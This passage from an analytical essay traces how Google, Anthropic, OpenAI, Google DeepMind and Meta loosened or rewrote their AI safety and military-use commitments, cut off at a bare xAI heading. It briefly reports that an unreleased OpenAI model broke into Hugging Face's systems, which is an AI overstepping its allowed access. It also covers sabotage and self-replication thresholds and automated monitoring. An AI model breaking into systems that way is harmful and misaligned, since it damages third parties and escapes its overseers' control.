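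So this was a silent revision too, even though Google announced that its principles had changed. The announcement probably helped people notice the removal. WIRED reported it the same day, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement from a privacy group, and other news organizations soon followed. Google's spokesperson declined to answer the Washington Post's specific questions about weapons and surveillance. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, the spokesperson referred it to Google's post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

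None of the three tenets rules anything out. In the post, Google makes a more general commitment that its work will "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and says it will assess whether the benefits of each project substantially outweigh the risks. It had promised a similar assessment in 2018, but had also listed things it would refuse outright, and it dropped those refusals in 2025.

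*Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) compares Google's old principles with its new ones. Google previously said it would not build technologies whose purpose contravened human rights. It now says it will use due diligence to align its work with "user goals, social responsibility", international law and human rights. The center calls this reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is a little harsh, since critics can quote Google's public commitment to international law. But human rights are now one consideration among several, and Google no longer publicly rules out projects that conflict with them.

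### Should democracies lead?

Hassabis and Manyika gave two main reasons for the update. The first was that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, so companies and governments needed common baseline principles. The second was global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote, "We believe democracies should lead in AI development", and said that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

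The post omits a step that would make its argument stronger. OpenAI supplies it in its 2026 principles: if democracies go without advanced AI while authoritarian states obtain it, the balance of power could shift against human rights and the rule of law. On this reasoning, a company that refuses all weapons work may make the world less safe, because its refusal restrains only the governments that would have been its customers. Someone who accepts this could think that Google's 2018 promise was a mistake, and that an honest company should withdraw it.

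Even so, the argument doesn't justify everything Google removed. It supports helping a democratic government defend itself, and perhaps build weapons. But it gives no reason to drop the promises to avoid surveillance that violates international norms and technology whose purpose contravenes human rights. Google says in the same post that respect for human rights is one of the values that should guide democracies. It could have deleted the item on weapons and kept the other three. NYU Stern's center accepts that Google wants to stay competitive, but says the company should justify the change and explain in detail which safeguards will replace the old commitment.

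EPIC, a critic of Google's change, noted that it came shortly after President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. The timing is consistent with Google adjusting to a new government, but it doesn't show why the company acted.

### Google's return to the Pentagon

Google received one of the four $200 million contracts in July 2025, five months after it dropped the list. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, using Google's Gemini models. Constantin (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* that the platform had 80,000 users at launch. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it in August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The 2018 list would have allowed much of what people do on such a platform, since it never excluded ordinary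 administrative work for the military.

Google confirmed that it had amended its Pentagon contract, and Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) dates the signing to April 27, 2026. The agreement on classified work lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), which relies on a report by The Information. Google said it was proud to support national security as part of a broad group of AI companies.

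Unlike OpenAI, Google has not published its terms, so outsiders know about them mostly from press reports, which suggest that Google accepted fewer limits. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, whereas Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) adds that the deal reportedly gives Google no veto over how the Pentagon uses the models. But the agreement limits domestic mass surveillance and requires appropriate human oversight of autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, according to a BBC report summarized in EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The same article includes Google's reply that it reviews public-sector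 contracts against its policies and principles.

It's unclear whether Google could have signed this agreement under the 2018 list. A lawyer might say yes, because injuring people isn't the main purpose of a general-purpose model like Gemini. But the list also covered technologies whose main "implementation" was to injure, and a company without a veto can't promise to keep its models out of such uses. If the reports are right, Google has used the freedom it gave itself in 2025.

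Google still turns down some weapons work, despite having dropped its limits. It entered a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, then withdrew in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* describes. In 2018, an outsider could have guessed from Google's published list that it would stay away from such a project, but by 2026 its public principles gave no basis for predicting either its entry or its withdrawal.

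Google's employees protested again, with less success. Fortune (2026) reported that close to 600 of them signed an open letter against the classified deal, which the company made anyway. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts. Two DeepMind researchers left in October, and one, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google's oversight of military uses was not meaningful or sufficient. In 2018 employees were the people best placed to punish Google for breaking its word. The later protest was smaller, and by then the company had no written promise they could hold it to.

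### How the two cases compare

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of pledge | A rule for customers | A principle about its own conduct |
| Age | The policy that contained it dated from February 2023 | Six years and eight months |
| Company's notice | A changelog line about clarity | A blog post about new principles that did not mention the old list |
| First press report | Two days later | The same day |
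| What remained | A ban on developing or using weapons | A general commitment to international law and human rights |
| Classified agreement | February 2026, "all lawful purposes" | April 2026, "any lawful government purpose" |

Google's promise lasted longer than OpenAI's policy, but Google removed its whole list at once, while OpenAI kept part of its ban. Google's promise might have seemed harder to drop because it was a statement of principle made after a public fight, and the company had repeated for years that the principles guided its work. OpenAI's ban was part of its terms for customers, which companies revise all the time. OpenAI's changelog lists more than a dozen revisions since 2021. A rival who trusted Google more because its promise was older and more solemn would have been right for some years, but would then have misjudged a bigger change.

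Both reversals became public quickly, so a rival needs less confidence that such a pledge will last before relying on it. The largest contracts also came well after the wording changed. OpenAI deleted its ban eighteen months before the July 2025 awards and more than two years before its classified agreement. Google dropped its limits five months before the awards and almost fifteen months before its own classified agreement. A foreign government that treated each deletion as a warning would have had time to prepare.

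There are two reasons not to make too much of this. First, OpenAI was already working with DARPA when it changed its policy, so anyone who took the old text at face value was wrong even before the deletion. Second, reporters were paying unusual attention to these promises. The Intercept had questioned OpenAI about its ban the year before, and Google's ban had been famous since 2018. The volunteer's summary for Open Terms Archive suggests that a less prominent change could easily pass without comment.

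Meta also opened its Llama models to American national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024. Anthropic took one of the July 2025 contracts, though it later fell out with the Pentagon over the limits it wanted to keep. By mid-2025, a company that refused all military work would have been an exception among the leading American developers.

The limits that matter most have moved from public web pages into contracts. A contract is firmer than a pledge in that neither side can rewrite it alone. But the only other party is the Pentagon, which by OpenAI's account proposed language calling for models that rarely refuse. The Pentagon is unlikely to object if a company offers to loosen the terms, and the public may never find out. Foreign readers have even less information. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a commentary published in China on the boundaries of American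 military AI, opens with the Pentagon's press release of May 1, 2026, which names eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, and mentions only one limit, that the use must be "lawful".

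## What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause?

OpenAI and Google had promised to turn down certain kinds of work. Anthropic promised a potentially greater sacrifice in September 2023, when the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy said it would stop building more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It replaced this promise with a much narrower one in February 2026.

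### How the promise worked

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. A system that only plays chess was ASL-1. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was ASL-2, because it showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but did not yet seem to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack, or show early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic did not define ASL-4, but promised to do so before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

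Each level had two sets of safeguards. Anthropic needed the first set before it could train or store a model at that level, and the second before anyone, including its own staff, could use the model. For ASL-3, the first set mostly concerned security. Criminals and terrorists had to be unlikely to steal the model's weights, and even a state should not be able to steal them without significant expense. The second set included a test in which world-class experts had to try, and fail, to get seriously dangerous help from the model. If Anthropic's ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to meet these requirements, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

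Anthropic planned to test its models at regular intervals to notice the danger in time. It measured their growth in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed without any improvements in training techniques. It would test a model each time this figure grew fourfold, and it aimed to set the tests to trigger a warning at a sixth of the level it considered dangerous. A model that fell just short of triggering a warning could then grow at most fourfold before the next test, so it would still be below the danger level.

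Anthropic promised to stop training and investigate if a test gave a warning and the security measures weren't ready. If the test turned out to be too cautious, the company would write a better one, update the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

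Anthropic drew attention to these commitments, calling the ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints". *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described the commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy that Anthropic was adopting unilaterally.

### How the exception for rivals grew

Version 1.0 gave Anthropic very little room to respond to competitors. The company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only if AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible.

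Anthropic would judge how dangerous a model was by comparing it with what people could already do without advanced AI. In a footnote, it excluded other companies' language models from that comparison because including them could start a "race to the bottom". If a rival's model could help someone build a biological weapon, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's model to do the same.

Version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024, contained a much wider exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research organization GovAI, compares the two exceptions. Under the new one, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The other developer no longer had to be a rogue state or threaten imminent catastrophe.

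The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the rest of the clause in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The rival's actions had to pose a serious risk to the world, and Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. Its reasoning is close to the argument the company had rejected a year earlier in its footnote about a race to the bottom.

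Readers could easily miss the change. The new exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not mention it in its changelog, which describes eleven notable changes in version 2.0 and is reprinted at the back of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the changelog, the company wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the promise to pause but gave the company more ways to avoid pausing. If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also stop training any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

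Two small updates in 2025 loosened requirements shortly before they would have mattered. In version 2.1, on March 31, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In version 2.2, on May 14, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Later that month, it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

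Anthropic disclosed both changes and gave reasons. It argued that few employees could steal a model, whereas many users could copy a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards), so a jailbreak was more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic may also have lacked the time to meet a stricter standard. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the later rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that some people had thought the company was aiming for security against even sophisticated employees, which he considers unrealistic in the time it had.

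### What version 3.0 kept

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. It divided Anthropic's old requirements into plans the company would carry out whatever its rivals did and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

| If AI systems could... | Anthropic will, whatever rivals do | Anthropic recommends that every leading developer |
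|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Significantly help expert teams to make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Apply protections of the same strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security against theft by states |
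| Sabotage the work of an AI company or a government, making a later catastrophe more likely | Publish details of its systems' capabilities and behavior, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that its systems will not do this |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyze all its critical AI development, and test its models' behavior | Make a strong argument that covers users, its own insiders and the AI systems themselves |

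Anthropic gave up its promise of stronger safeguards, though Williams and Freund point out that it didn't lower any it already had. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development to have at least enough security to stop foreign states from stealing it. Version 3.0 only recommends that kind of security.

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, this meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. A model that could help experts design a new biological weapon would not trigger either promise unless it also met this test.

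In the first situation, Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is close to having, such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

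Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model that it can't make safe, and a company with poor safeguards is two months behind. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it doesn't have a clear lead and its competitors aren't all safe. This is roughly the situation it had in mind when it rewrote the policy, since it argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

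Under another clause, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

Anthropic's promise to match safe competitors is conditional, which may make it easier for rivals to believe, but it depends on evidence that the company may never have. Karnofsky acknowledges that Anthropic can hardly tell what safeguards its competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are. He describes the appendix as a signal of intentions and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small.

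### Reports in place of a pause

Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of document. One is the *Risk Report*, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The reports cover all its public models, and any internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals are already creating similar risks, it must also describe what it knows about those rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

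Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a list of safety goals, such as finding unconventional ways to secure models against the most capable attackers. The company publicly grades its own progress, but calls these goals "not hard commitments". By April 2026 it had met two of them, including launching the security research.

These documents give outsiders information that version 1.0 did not require, especially about models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they don't oblige the company to stop, and it could conclude in a Risk Report that a model was very dangerous and still release it. Version 3.0 required review by outside experts only if a report covered a highly capable model and left out information that readers would need to judge the risk.

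Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July.

| Version | Effective in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research, and stated that Anthropic may pause in cases that the appendix doesn't cover |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
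| 3.4 | July 8 | Revised the AI research threshold again, and required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a Risk Report |

Version 3.2 does tighten the policy, because it gives people with no financial stake in the company a power they didn't have before. Version 3.1 changes less. Anthropic now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer, but as it explains on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), it was always free to do so and still doesn't have to.

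The changes to the AI research threshold matter because this threshold also defines the "highly capable" models for which Anthropic might have to delay. Anthropic can therefore change when its promise to delay applies without editing the promise itself. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is probably the reason. This second condition isn't met if AI tools greatly accelerate progress but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace the same.

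### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. One is that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished.

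Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain results weakened that case. Its second reason for changing the promise was the political climate. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness and economic growth, which made them harder to persuade.

Anthropic's third reason was that it might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the think tank RAND, which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is a good reason to doubt the old promise, but it was not new. RAND published the report in 2024, and a year later, in version 2.2, Anthropic still wrote that it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient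 investment and advance planning".

Karnofsky adds that the old policy created perverse incentives. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could therefore do the company enormous damage. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result, but says he felt the pressure.

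On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the old policy's threshold of being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on judgments that were "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed safety argument, not to pause. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold, then removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

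The argument about incentives is partly persuasive, because a company that must stop if it reports bad news has a reason not to find any. But the promise was meaningful for the same reason, since a pause that didn't hurt the company would not restrain it. Anthropic could have dealt with the incentive by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky says that outside review is still experimental and that qualified, independent reviewers are hard to find. That explains why Anthropic did not rely on outsiders immediately, but it doesn't show that the company had to drop the pause.

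Karnofsky thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected it to make the company look "deluded and over-alarmist" and to encourage its competitors. Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem, in which no developer can safely hold back unless others do too. Karnofsky is more pessimistic. He doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity and would race even if they fully trusted Anthropic's promise.

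Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They had always thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. In their view, the company could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used the exception for rivals. The second option would have tempted it to play down how much it was adding to the risk. They think it was better to drop the promise openly and publish more about the dangers.

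They approve with reservations. They expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and worry that other companies will loosen their own policies without publishing comparable reports. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as a promise to spend a minimum amount on its safety goals. They argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

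Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern in a TIME report that Mowshowitz quotes. Under the old policy, a single dangerous capability could act as a tripwire and halt development. Without tripwires, the danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that the old tripwires did not work very well either, but they at least forced the company to decide.

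### What staff had told outsiders

Many critics accept that the old policy was unworkable but object that Anthropic had let people believe it was firm. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind them even if they were later tempted to break it. By his account, staff also said they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it. Habryka told them this was unrealistic, and says they dismissed his doubts.

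Most of this evidence is one person's memories of private conversations. Habryka also cites a public exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the key sentence. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. His reply can be read that way, but someone deciding whether to trust Anthropic could easily have taken more from it.

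The best support for Habryka comes from Anthropic's own employees. Drake Thomas, who prefers the new policy, thinks the exchange with Hubinger is a poor example. But he agrees that much of version 1.0, and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024, presented the commitments as much more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgment and includes himself in the criticism. Karnofsky likewise writes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that the company is responsible for that.

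People may have acted on this impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, says Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures at a time when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas accepts that the policy played some role in recruitment. He rejects the point about regulation because he thinks the original aim was to show that such commitments worked, so that governments could later write them into law.

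Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting that it wasn't going to keep its promises, which he thinks was much better than quietly breaking them later. But he argues that people had relied on those promises, and that the reversal makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. In his view, Anthropic's policy now contains "no commitments, only statements of intent". He also sees a pattern, because staff had earlier given many people the impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. He concedes that Anthropic may never strictly have promised not to.

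Karnofsky is frustrated that people treat any loosening of these policies as dishonorable, and wishes they would ask whether each change is good. He says he would have proposed a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected this reaction. Mowshowitz replies that the threat of such a reaction enforced the promise. He suspects that Anthropic will now use its rivals as an excuse to continue at almost any level of risk, but has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

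### Was the promise ever firm?

Anthropic's defenders are right that the promise was never absolute. The company could amend the policy with its board's approval from the start, and from October 2024 it also had the wider exception for rivals. Karnofsky points out that METR suggested a similar exception when it introduced these policies in 2023, and says he never wanted responsible developers to slow down while others raced ahead.

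But Anthropic did not include METR's suggestion in version 1.0, which it published that September. That version had only the exception for extreme emergencies, and in the footnote Anthropic refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as an excuse. Karnofsky describes the commitments to pause as "implied", yet one of the initial commitments Anthropic listed was to pause before a model's capabilities outstripped the security measures in place ("We commit to pause training"). For the policy's first thirteen months, a reader could reasonably have taken this as a promise to pause regardless of what ordinary competitors did.

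Version 2.0 made the promise more conditional by adding an exception, but this applied only if a rival acted first. Anthropic did not invoke it. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company needed the exception, and says this wouldn't obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because staff would have had to work with two incompatible plans, and partly because abandoning the promise at the last moment might have encouraged other companies to race.

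Version 3.0 therefore changed Anthropic's commitment rather than just spelling out an existing condition. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and could lower it if rivals didn't match it. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. If nobody knows what rivals are doing, Anthropic can now continue where the old policy required it to stop. Anthropic's own description of the change supports the critics, because it writes in version 3.0 that its previous policy had committed it to making its own models acceptably safe "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

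Anthropic reversed its promise to pause but did not breach it. It changed the text through its own procedure and, by its own account, before any model had reached a level that would have required a pause. It rewrote the promise rather than retracting it, since a narrower promise to delay remains in the appendix. The company didn't hide the change, but the word "pause" doesn't appear in the announcement of version 3.0, and readers could learn only from Karnofsky's post that he considered this the biggest change.

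The published policy also no longer reflected the company's thinking. Thomas recalls that many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for the change the following month. Anthropic then published versions 2.1 and 2.2, and version 2.2 still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A competitor who relied on that sentence in May 2025 couldn't have known that Karnofsky, who was leading work on the policy, had already spent three months trying to replace it.

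## How have other developers rewritten their safety frameworks?

Anthropic's main competitors also rewrote their safety frameworks during the same period. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made some of their safeguards depend on what other developers do. Meta relaxed its rule against releasing dangerous models, and xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often its models could be dishonest. All four also added commitments, and one of Google DeepMind's revisions tightened its framework more than it loosened it.

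### OpenAI

OpenAI replaced the trial version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised a "sharper focus" on the risks that matter most and "stronger requirements" for reducing them. The new text, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), says the company revised the policy because it expected its models to become capable of real harm soon, was releasing them more often and needed tests that could keep up, and had learned from more than a year of using the first version. These reasons are sensible, but OpenAI mostly loosened its existing commitments. By Zhu's count, it weakened or removed 30, strengthened two and added ten new ones.

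The most important addition was the competitor clause. If another company develops or releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". The full clause appears in a policy brief for GovAI by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. It sets five conditions:

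- OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.
- It must share information to support that last claim.

These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's exception of October 2024, which applied even if a rival was only about to cross a threshold. OpenAI's clause also covers only the capability in question, so a rival's release of a model with weak biological safeguards wouldn't excuse weaker protection against cyberattacks. But OpenAI decides whether it has met each condition. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the second condition doesn't cover an increase in smaller harms.

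The first condition may be the hardest to meet. Companies rarely reveal everything about their safeguards, and the clause covers systems that a rival has developed but not released. OpenAI may almost never be able to use the clause if it interprets "rigorously" strictly, but if it relies only on what a rival publishes, it may lower its safeguards by mistake.

OpenAI also openly moved some risks to a less demanding category. The trial version had tracked "Model Autonomy" as a single risk. The new version split it up and kept only AI self-improvement as a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards. OpenAI moved the ability to survive and replicate without human help to a list of research categories, saying it did not yet understand that threat well enough. It plans to track this risk again if a model shows the ability. According to Fortune (2025), critics also objected that OpenAI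 had replaced mandatory testing for the ability to spread disinformation with a voluntary consideration.

OpenAI's twelve-item changelog omitted some changes. Besides the lost promise of outside access, Zhu found a new footnote about models that OpenAI derives from one below the High threshold, for example by training a smaller model to imitate it, compressing it, or training it further. Under the footnote, these derived models will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. That is reasonable for a compressed copy, which is unlikely to be more dangerous than the original, but less reassuring for a model trained further, because the training can add skills the original lacked.

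The 2025 framework also says that if a model reaches the Critical threshold for biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stronger security controls.

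Eleven days later, OpenAI said it would also change the framework. By then, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching or reaching thresholds mostly dating from 2023. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

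This may well turn out to be a tightening. The measures OpenAI announced that day included stronger isolation for risky experiments and automated monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold, and described the safeguards it was preparing for the model's release. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". But when a company rewrites a rule just as the rule starts to bind, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or found the rule inconvenient. It would help to know whether the new text keeps the instruction to halt.

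Like Anthropic, OpenAI had already separated its legal duties from its voluntary promises. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. This document has a lower bar for serious harm than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its highest level for cyberattacks uses nearly the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold but omits the instruction to halt development. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, but it names only the new document as its framework under California's law. OpenAI may therefore be able to change the Preparedness Framework's rule for halting, or its competitor clause, without triggering the state's thirty-day deadline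 for explaining a revision.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind removed the "2x" example and the fixed baseline of 2020 to 2024 from its threshold for models that accelerate AI research when it published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Google's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened".

To see why the baseline matters, suppose AI progress is already running at 1.8 times the 2020–2024 rate because companies have spent more on chips, and a new model raises it to 2.4 times. Under the old wording, the rate of progress has more than doubled. Measured against the recent rate, it has risen by only a third, and Google could argue that this isn't "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

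Google may have decided that "2x" was arbitrary or that nobody could measure it reliably, but other companies have set numbers. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a model that produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. That will also be hard to measure, but OpenAI can't quietly move the starting point because the threshold fixes it at 2024.

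Version 3.0 is also vaguer about who makes decisions. Google named three internal councils in the previous version but now refers to an "appropriate governance function". This makes it harder for an outsider to ask whether the responsible body has met and what it decided.

Google also changed how far its safeguards depend on other companies. In version 2.0, published in February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Read literally, this could have excused Google from almost anything in the document. Google deleted the sentence in version 3.0 but added narrower provisions. One lets Google lower its recommended security for a model whose capabilities aren't "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security".

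Researchers have described this change differently. Williams and colleagues think Google introduced the idea of judging its risks against competitors' in version 2.0, whereas Zhu records it as new in version 3.0 and counts it as a weakening. They disagree partly about what to count, since the sentence in version 2.0 concerned whether Google would adopt the protocols at all, and the provisions in version 3.0 concern particular decisions. A rival might reasonably prefer the later text, because it gives Google an excuse in fewer situations and the rival can at least check which models are publicly available.

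In April 2026 Google published version 3.1 of its safety framework, which strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven. It was one of the few revisions in Zhu's study that strengthened more commitments than it weakened. In its changelog, Google clearly identified eight of the ten changes that strengthened commitments, but none of the six that weakened them.

### Meta

By March 28, 2025, within two months of publishing its first framework, Meta had replaced the file with a different text without announcing the change. Both texts were labeled "version 1.1", so a citation to that version could refer to either set of rules. The new text narrowed the framework to models that exceed the frontier. It also changed what would stop a release, from a model's contribution to "a catastrophic outcome" to its contribution to "a threat scenario", meaning one of the routes to catastrophe that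 Meta had identified.

The second version, published in April 2026, relaxed the "Do not release" rule. But Zhu had found 49 commitments in the first version, and Meta added 57 more, strengthened 13 of the existing ones and weakened 11. On these figures, Meta now promises much more than it did in 2025.

It is hard to say whether the policy became stricter overall. Zhu's count gives every commitment the same weight, but a rule about whether Meta may release a dangerous model matters more than a rule about how it documents a test. Rivals can be reassured about how carefully Meta works, but they now have a less useful guide to when it will stop, because that depends on how Meta judges its own safeguards.

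### xAI

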